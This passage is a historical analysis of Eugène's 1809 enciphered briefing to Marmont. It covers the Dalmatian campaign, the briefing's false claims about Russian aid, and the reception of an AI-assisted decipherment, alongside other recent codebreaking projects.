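Giving up Warsaw kept Poniatowski's army together. He moved south along the Vistula into Austrian Galicia, where the Polish population welcomed him, and took Lublin, Sandomierz and the fortress of Zamość in May. Ferdinand had to leave Warsaw at the start of June to protect Austrian territory. Poniatowski entered Cracow on 15 July, three days after the armistice that ended the fighting on the Danube. He thus carried out the letter's threat to Cracow, but through a campaign that nobody in Milan or Paris could have foreseen in March.

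The statement about Russia was false. No Russian army was marching against Austria in March 1809. Antipov reports that days before Eugène wrote, Napoleon had ordered his officials to spread the idea that the Russians would soon move, although he did not yet know whether they would. Eugène therefore gave Marmont, as fact, a rumour that Napoleon had made up for other audiences. Eugène may have believed it himself, since Napoleon had little reason to tell him otherwise.

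The expectation of Russian help had some basis. At Erfurt in October 1808, Tsar Alexander had promised to join Napoleon if Austria attacked. But Alexander was fighting Sweden over Finland and preparing to resume his war with Turkey, and he did not want Austria destroyed for the benefit of France and the Poles. He privately told the Austrian ambassador that his troops would avoid fighting as far as they could.

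He kept that promise better than the one he had made to Napoleon. Prince Golitsyn's army, more than 30,000 strong, did not enter Galicia until 3 June, nearly eight weeks after the war began. Thiers calls it an army of observation sent "sous prétexte de coopérer avec la France" (on the pretext of cooperating with France). It advanced slowly, lost only a few men fighting the Austrians, and quarrelled with the Poles over the towns they had taken. At Cracow the Austrians let a Russian advance guard in first, and Poniatowski had to insist on his right to enter.

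Marmont could not have relied on the Russians for anything, though they helped the French a little because the Austrians could not be certain that they would stay passive. At the peace, the tsar was rewarded with the district of Tarnopol in eastern Galicia, which had about 400,000 inhabitants.

### Marmont's first attempt

Marmont faced General Andreas von Stoichevich. Stoichevich's troops came mostly from the Croatian border regiments, whose men held land in return for military service and knew the mountains well. Modern estimates put his force at about 8,000 regulars, along with militia and armed villagers. Marmont's figure of 21,600 infantry is more than twice as high, probably because it includes every battalion at full strength and second-line units that were never all present.

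On 8 March Eugène estimated that the opposing force was a third larger than Marmont's, which comes to about 13,000 men if he meant the field army that Marmont took to the frontier. His estimate was quite close to the actual number if the militia is included. The word "rabble" in the briefing described only the weaker part of the opposition.

Late in April Stoichevich crossed the Zermagna and pushed back the French outposts. Marmont attacked up the valley on the 30th, but the ground was steep and broken, the Croatian troops fought stubbornly, and the French had to withdraw. If Marmont had read the advice at the end of the briefing by then, it would have seemed a poor description of these troops.

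Over the next fortnight, the Austrian command took several regular battalions from Stoichevich to strengthen John's army, and John began his retreat from the Adige. Marmont had been waiting for such news.

### The May victories and the road to Laibach

Marmont set out again in mid-May with two divisions, under Generals Montrichard and Clausel. The divisions had about 10,000 men by his own count and up to 13,000 by other counts.

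| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 May | Marmont storms the position on Mount Kitta, near Pribudić, and captures Stoichevich |
| 17 May | he beats the Austrian rearguard at Gračac |
| 21–22 May | he forces the crossings of the river Lika near Gospić |
| 25 May | last rearguard fight, at Žuta Lokva |
| 28 May | he reaches Fiume |
| 3 June | he enters Laibach |
| 26 June | he arrives at Graz |
| 5–6 July | battle of Wagram |
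| 10–11 July | battle of Znaim |
| 12 July | Napoleon makes him a marshal |

The capture of Stoichevich on the first day was lucky and left a colonel in command of the Austrians. They still fought hard at Gospić, where the river and its steep banks forced Marmont to spread out his troops. He lost around a thousand men there, close to a tenth of his army, and had no replacements. The Austrians then escaped to the east, so he had opened the road without destroying the force that had blocked it.

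Antipov says that later events confirmed part of the letter's information, and he mentions that Marmont entered Laibach, one of the towns it names. This is weak confirmation, because Macdonald had taken Laibach for the French twelve days earlier, and Marmont's arrival in June doesn't show whether Austrian troops were there in March. John's invasion in April is much better evidence that they were.

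The march was still a considerable achievement. In about three weeks, Marmont brought a small army through about 270 kilometres of mountains, measured in a straight line, fought four actions and kept his guns. He also carried out the instructions Napoleon had given him in January.

### Graz, Wagram and Znaim

Marmont played a more modest part in the rest of the campaign. In June Napoleon wanted him to move quickly against Ignaz Gyulai, who commanded the Austrian and Croatian troops left in the south and was trying to relieve the citadel of Graz. General Broussier's French division reached the city first. During the night of 25 June, two battalions of Broussier's 84th Regiment held a cemetery in the suburbs against many times their number, and Napoleon later gave the regiment the motto "Un contre dix" ("One against ten") for it. Marmont arrived on the 26th, and Gyulai retreated before the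 two French forces could trap him. Napoleon complained that Marmont had manoeuvred badly and should have arrived days earlier.

Napoleon then called Marmont to the Danube, where he was gathering every available corps for a second attempt to cross below Vienna. Marmont arrived with about 10,000 men just as the battle of Wagram began on 5 July. Napoleon kept him in reserve beside the Imperial Guard for most of the fighting. When Sebeleva writes that Marmont distinguished himself at Wagram, she gives him credit that belongs more to Macdonald, Davout and Masséna.

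Marmont had a larger role in the pursuit. On 10 July he caught up with Charles's army at Znaim (now Znojmo, in the Czech Republic) and attacked at once with his own corps, some Bavarians and cavalry. He had badly underestimated the Austrians' numbers and was heavily outnumbered for most of a day, but he held on until Masséna and Napoleon arrived on the 11th. The Austrians asked for an armistice that evening.

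The next day Napoleon promoted Marmont, Macdonald and Oudinot to marshal. Soldiers joked that France had chosen Macdonald, the army had chosen Oudinot and friendship had chosen Marmont. The joke was unfair to Marmont, who had brought his corps from the Adriatic to Moravia in two months, but it suggests that his contemporaries did not think the Dalmatian campaign alone was enough to make him a marshal.

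### Did the letter help him?

Sebeleva's account suggests that the letter contributed to Marmont's success. For that to be true, he must have received it, believed it and acted differently because of it. No published document shows that he even received it. He does not acknowledge it in the letters he printed, and nobody has found a reply.

The timing also suggests that the briefing's survey of the armies did not persuade Marmont to be bold. A courier who left Milan in late March and got through would probably have reached Zara in April. Marmont made no serious move until 30 April, and his successful one began in mid-May, about a week after Eugène's victory on the Piave. This fits his own explanation that he was waiting for success in Italy.

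Marmont had already been told to advance, in the January instructions and in Eugène's earlier letters in March, so he did not need this letter for that. Nor did he need advice on how to treat irregular fighters. Near Castelnovo in 1806 he had attacked the Russians and some 9,000 armed mountain people with only 5,900 men. He writes that he set out two hours after hearing that the Russians had left their positions, and marched through the night with men who had put down their packs. From experience, he judged the irregulars more carefully than Eugène did. He thought that half of them came within range and only a quarter fought bravely, but that the mass of them still kept an army busy and could become dangerous in a moment of disorder.

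Relying on the briefing might have harmed Marmont. If the briefing reached him in early April, believing its report of 80,000 men in Friuli and Russians on the march would have given him every reason to enter Croatia as soon as the war began. A week later he would have been in the mountains, with Stoichevich's troops still at full strength, while Eugène was retreating from Sacile. Marmont had feared exactly this and avoided it by waiting.

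The letter may have reached Marmont and encouraged him, or helped him judge which Austrian corps were on the road to Laibach. A note in his papers or an officer's report could still show that, but until one is found, the letter cannot be counted among the causes of his success.

### How far Austria ran to its ruin

In mid-May, Eugène's forecast that Austria was "hastening toward her ruin" looked right. Charles had lost the campaign in Bavaria, John was in retreat, and Napoleon had entered Vienna on 13 May. The forecast looked much less certain after 21 and 22 May, when Charles beat Napoleon at Aspern and Essling. The French were trying to cross the Danube just below Vienna, and the river carried away their bridges. Each side lost more than 20,000 men. It was the first major battle that Napoleon himself had lost in ten years as ruler of France.

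The briefing listed the Tyrol and Dresden among the positions from which the French and their allies threatened Austria, but they lost both during the war. A peasant rising drove the Bavarians out of the Tyrol, and they had to send most of Lefebvre's corps to deal with it. In June Austrian troops and German volunteers were able to occupy Dresden because Bernadotte had marched the Saxon army south to join Napoleon.

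Napoleon won the war by giving up the ring of armies and bringing most of them to one place. At Wagram he had Davout, Masséna, Oudinot, Bernadotte, Eugène, Marmont and one of Lefebvre's Bavarian divisions. Of the forces Eugène had listed, only the Poles, the Russians and the rest of the Bavarians were elsewhere. Even with more than 150,000 men, Napoleon needed two days to defeat Charles, and each side lost well over 30,000. The Austrian army left the field in good order.

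Austria signed a harsh peace at Schönbrunn on 14 October. It lost about three and a half million subjects, its whole Adriatic coast, and Cracow, which went to the Duchy of Warsaw. It also had to pay 85 million francs and agreed to keep no more than 150,000 soldiers. Of the four towns where Eugène had placed the Austrians, Laibach and Villach went to France, Salzburg passed to Bavaria, and Klagenfurt stayed Austrian. The Austrian state went bankrupt in 1811, so "ruin" was close to the truth, at least financially.

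Austria remained a great power. Emperor Francis kept his throne and most of his lands. Napoleon married Francis's daughter Marie Louise in the spring of 1810, and in August 1813 Austria joined the alliance that drove him out of Germany. Eugène was right that Austria would lose the war of 1809 and suffer badly for it. He was wrong to suggest that troop numbers made its defeat certain, and his count depended on about 95,000 soldiers who were not there and an ally who had not moved.

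Marmont came out of the war a marshal and in charge of the Illyrian Provinces, which Napoleon formed by joining Dalmatia to the territory he had taken from Austria. In November 1809 Marmont travelled through Friuli to Laibach and set up his headquarters there.

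## What historians gain from the text

The briefing shows that Eugène carried out the order of 16 March and how he worded the result, neither of which was known before September 2026. Historians could already find out where Napoleon's armies were from the order, which has been in print since 1865, and the records of the individual corps give better numbers than either document.

| Subject | In print before 2026 | New in the briefing |
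|---|---|---|
| French and allied armies | Napoleon's list in the order of 16 March | Eugène gave Marmont the same list, with similar numbers |
| Army of Friuli | Eugène's admission on 18 April that most of it had been near the Adige | he had told Marmont that it had 80,000 men |
| Austrian positions | Laibach, Klagenfurt and Villach, in Eugène's letter of 8 March | Salzburg |
| Russia | a firm ally, in Eugène's letter of 14 March | its troops are supposedly on the march |
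| Opposition on Marmont's road | "a handful of…" in the order | "a few troops or a gathering of rabble" |

Most of the last column concerns what Eugène told Marmont, and some of that was wrong. Anyone who relied on the briefing for troop positions would be misled.

The false statements are still useful because they affect how historians read letters they already had. On its own, Eugène's admission to Marmont on 18 April looks like an ordinary account of a bad start. It now looks more like a correction, since he had given Marmont a very different picture three or four weeks earlier.

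### The additions Church claims

Church calls one part of his write-up "New to the record". In the abstract he claims a full working reading, a new date of March 1809, and a place for the letter in the two weeks before Austria invaded Bavaria. The reading is certainly new, though "full" slightly overstates it because five signs are doubtful. The third claim isn't separate from the second, since the letter's place in the war follows from its date.

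The new date makes the letter easier to find, because a historian searching for papers on the war of 1809 would probably have passed over one labelled 1807.

Church also offers his transcription, key and script for download. Other researchers may find these more useful than the text. They can try the key on other letters and test their own codebreaking software on a cipher with a known solution.

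The word "canailles" is a smaller gain for historians. DeepTech treats it as certain that the phrase reached Marmont, but the sheet shows only what Eugène's clerk enciphered.

### How the order became a letter

Napoleon decided what Marmont should be told, which cipher to use and what type of officer would carry the letter. He left Eugène's headquarters to write it. In 1806 Eugène had copied the emperor's instructions word for word, but this time he rewrote them.

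Eugène added a courteous opening with the dates of his earlier letters and reworded the remark about the enemy on Marmont's road. But he listed the armies in Napoleon's order and kept most of the numbers. If the figure for Friuli also came from Paris, Eugène felt free to change the emperor's wording but not his facts, even about an army that Eugène himself commanded.

Any differences in the numbers would be the best evidence of Eugène's own judgement, because they could show whether he updated a figure, rounded it or made a mistake. An edition with the two French texts side by side would let historians check this quickly and see which of the remarks about Austria and Russia were his.

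Eugène's survey runs from the Vistula to the Adriatic, although Marmont had a small army and could do nothing about most of what it described. Eugène may have told him so much partly because the January instructions expected Marmont to act alone if couriers stopped getting through, and he would then have had to make sense of rumours. If he heard that the Austrians had entered Munich, for example, he could work out from the list that they had pushed back Lefebvre's Bavarians and that Davout's much larger corps was probably still intact.

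The briefing gave Marmont a wide view of the war but no more freedom to act, because he still had to wait for an order to march.

The encouragement is harder to separate from the information, because Eugène used the survey itself to encourage Marmont. Marmont could send scouts to look at the Croatian troops opposite him, but he had no quick way of checking what the briefing said about the army in Friuli or the Russians, two of the subjects on which it misled him most.

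Eugène may have believed the rumour about the Russians himself, so he did not necessarily set out to deceive Marmont. One letter also cannot establish that Napoleon's headquarters routinely misled distant generals. Historians would have to compare it with surveys sent to other commanders that spring, preferably ones whose original orders also survive.

### What else the key could read

Church's key covers 155 signs, roughly 115 more than the partial one on ARCSI's site.

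With it, a historian who found another letter in the same cipher should be able to read nearly all of it at once. I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who worked together on breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, devised a rule that gives a rough idea of how much would be missing. To estimate the share of unfamiliar signs in a new text, one divides the number of signs that have occurred only once so far by the length of the text already read. If the five doubtful signs are the only ones of this kind, the result is

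5 / 1,300 ≈ 0.4%.

A second letter of the same length would then contain about five cipher units that the key does not cover. More signs may occur only once, but even if forty did, the key would miss about 3 percent of the units, and readers could usually fill the gaps from the surrounding French. The second letter would probably also settle some of the doubtful signs.

Finding such a letter is the harder part. The key might work on anything that Eugène and Marmont enciphered between September 1806, when Eugène sent Marmont a cipher, and the summer of 1809, when Marmont joined the main army. Nobody knows whether they changed it during that time. April and May 1809 are the most promising months, because the war had closed the land route and both men had urgent news to send. Eugène's letter of 10 April, announcing the outbreak of war, is one candidate.

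Marmont's replies would be even more useful. Eugène listed his own letters by date, and if Marmont acknowledged them the same way, one reply could show whether the briefing had arrived.

A duplicate of the briefing would be an excellent test of the key, though it would add nothing to the account of events. The key would have to decode two different strings of signs into the same French text.

Nobody has yet reported another letter in this cipher, but Tant's table may be a clue that one exists. The table has no sign for X, which any French key needs for words such as "deux" and "aux", so he probably did not have the complete key. It does have a sign for K, which French hardly uses except in foreign names. Both details would make sense if he had reconstructed the table from a short deciphered passage containing a name like Klagenfurt. That passage could have come from this letter or from another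 one. However, the empty spaces beside the table's 29 words suggest a key form that someone had only partly filled in. Tant's notes on his source would probably show which explanation is right, and they might lead to more papers in the same file.

### The missing original

The 1969 photograph shows one side of the sheet. Nobody has published the location of the original, and how it got from Eugène's office to Vilcoq is unknown. The army's historical archive at Vincennes is the obvious place to look, since Vilcoq was an officer writing in an army journal.

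Vincennes is also a good place to look for the key, since Cipherbrain reports that Bouchaudy found the great cipher there. With Eugène's original key, historians could settle the five doubtful signs without arguing over which word makes better French.

The back of the sheet may have an address, a seal or a note of the date it arrived. These could show whether the sheet is the letter that went to Dalmatia, a duplicate, or a copy that stayed in Milan.

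The plate shows no French written between the rows of cipher, where a recipient might have noted the solution. This is weak evidence that Marmont's staff never worked on the sheet, because they could just as well have used separate paper, as Caffarelli's staff did in 1812.

A record of whether and when Marmont received the briefing would help historians more than settling any of the doubtful words. If he had it in early April, he stayed on his frontier for weeks despite Eugène's optimistic survey, and historians would want to know whether he disbelieved Eugène or had already heard about the defeat at Sacile. If the letter arrived in May or never arrived, his waiting needs no such explanation.

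### Reactions

The most widely quoted response was Michael Rowe's comparison of the letter to the Rosetta Stone. Live Science, which interviewed him, wrote that the news had excited historians, while Linternaute mentioned enthusiasm among some specialists and gave Rowe as its example.

Rowe's argument for testing AI on a letter with known contents is sound as far as it goes, because an independent source, here the order of 16 March, can expose mistakes before anyone trusts the method on unknown texts. But the real Rosetta Stone gave scholars the same decree in Greek and Egyptian, while Eugène's letter is only a rewritten version of the order. Comparing the two is a good check on the armies, commanders and numbers, but a much weaker one on individual words, where the remaining doubts are.

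The letter was also an easier test than many others would be, because the model started with Tant's table, the language was ordinary French and the subject was well documented. The model's success is therefore weak evidence of how a model would do with a short letter in an unidentified language and no partial key. Researchers cannot estimate an error rate from one letter. They would need to try the same method on many enciphered letters with known solutions, ideally unpublished ones that no model could have seen in training.

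Linternaute adds that an AI's decipherment is not historical proof. That is too sceptical if it means that readers have to trust the model's reading, because they can run the script and check the signs. But a correct reading proves only what the writer put on the page. Historians still have to ask whether he was right and whether anyone received the briefing.

Others doubted that the result was new. Bored Panda's *After Remaining Undeciphered For Over 200 Years, A Letter From Napoleon*, an article on an entertainment site, reports that some sceptics said the letter had been decoded years ago and was available for anyone to read, and links this claim to a post on X. Tomokiyo, who keeps track of such solutions, still listed the letter as unsolved in September, so he would have had to miss any earlier decipherment. The sceptics may have been thinking of Napoleon's order, which anyone could read.

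The letter changes little in the history of 1809. It gives no reason to redate a battle or revise our account of a commander's plans, and nobody can connect it to a decision Marmont made. A historian of the campaign could leave it out without misleading anyone. It deserves more space in a study of how Napoleon controlled distant armies, or in a life of Eugène, because both the order and the resulting letter survive and can be compared.

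### Other decipherments in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 three specialists, Norbert Biermann, George Lasry and Tomokiyo, solved a letter that William Perwich had written to the English minister Lord Arlington in April 1670. According to The National Archives' *Secret diplomatic message deciphered after 350 years*, they used codebreaking software they had developed and did extensive work by hand, partly because Perwich had left out a couple of letters when enciphering. Perwich had written that the soldiers were grumbling that the king had grown cool towards them.

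Waldispühl divided the work in a similar way with a coded letter from the 1570s, in which the Holy Roman Emperor Maximilian II campaigned to become king of Poland-Lithuania. According to the University of Oslo, she could not fully understand the machine's result, looked for its mistakes by hand and kept updating the key it was using. In Church's project, GPT-6 Astra itself did much of this correction by going back to the image.

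DeepTech describes two German army Enigma messages from 1941 on which AI models did much of the work. Leffen's message had only 82 letters. Astra chose it and found that an already solved message from the same day contained the place name Rosenow twice. It guessed that the name also appeared in Leffen's message and used that guess to find the key. Frode Weierud, a specialist who runs a website on old ciphers, checked the result. For the other message, Jack Willis gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 his own codebreaking tools and historical material. The final search took under fourteen minutes on an Apple computer, not counting preparation.

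The solution to a German radio message of 1918 is less certain. DeepTech reports that Astra took a key from published historical material and compared the times and places in the resulting text with the log of the British warship HMS *Canterbury*. But the dates of the key and the message do not quite match, and nobody has independently reproduced the solution, so specialists still have to decide whether the key belongs to the message.

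Inria, the French national institute for computer science, wants to make this sort of work routine. Its project "Back in Time" brings together historians, cryptographers and AI specialists to build a tool that can transcribe and decipher old diplomatic and military letters, Blick reports. Thousands of such documents lie unread in European archives, and cryptographer Cécile Pierrot, who leads the project's research, says that for whole centuries historians are completely in the dark. Her team still wants to improve the model's performance. Historians will be important for checking its results, because most of these letters will have no matching printed order.
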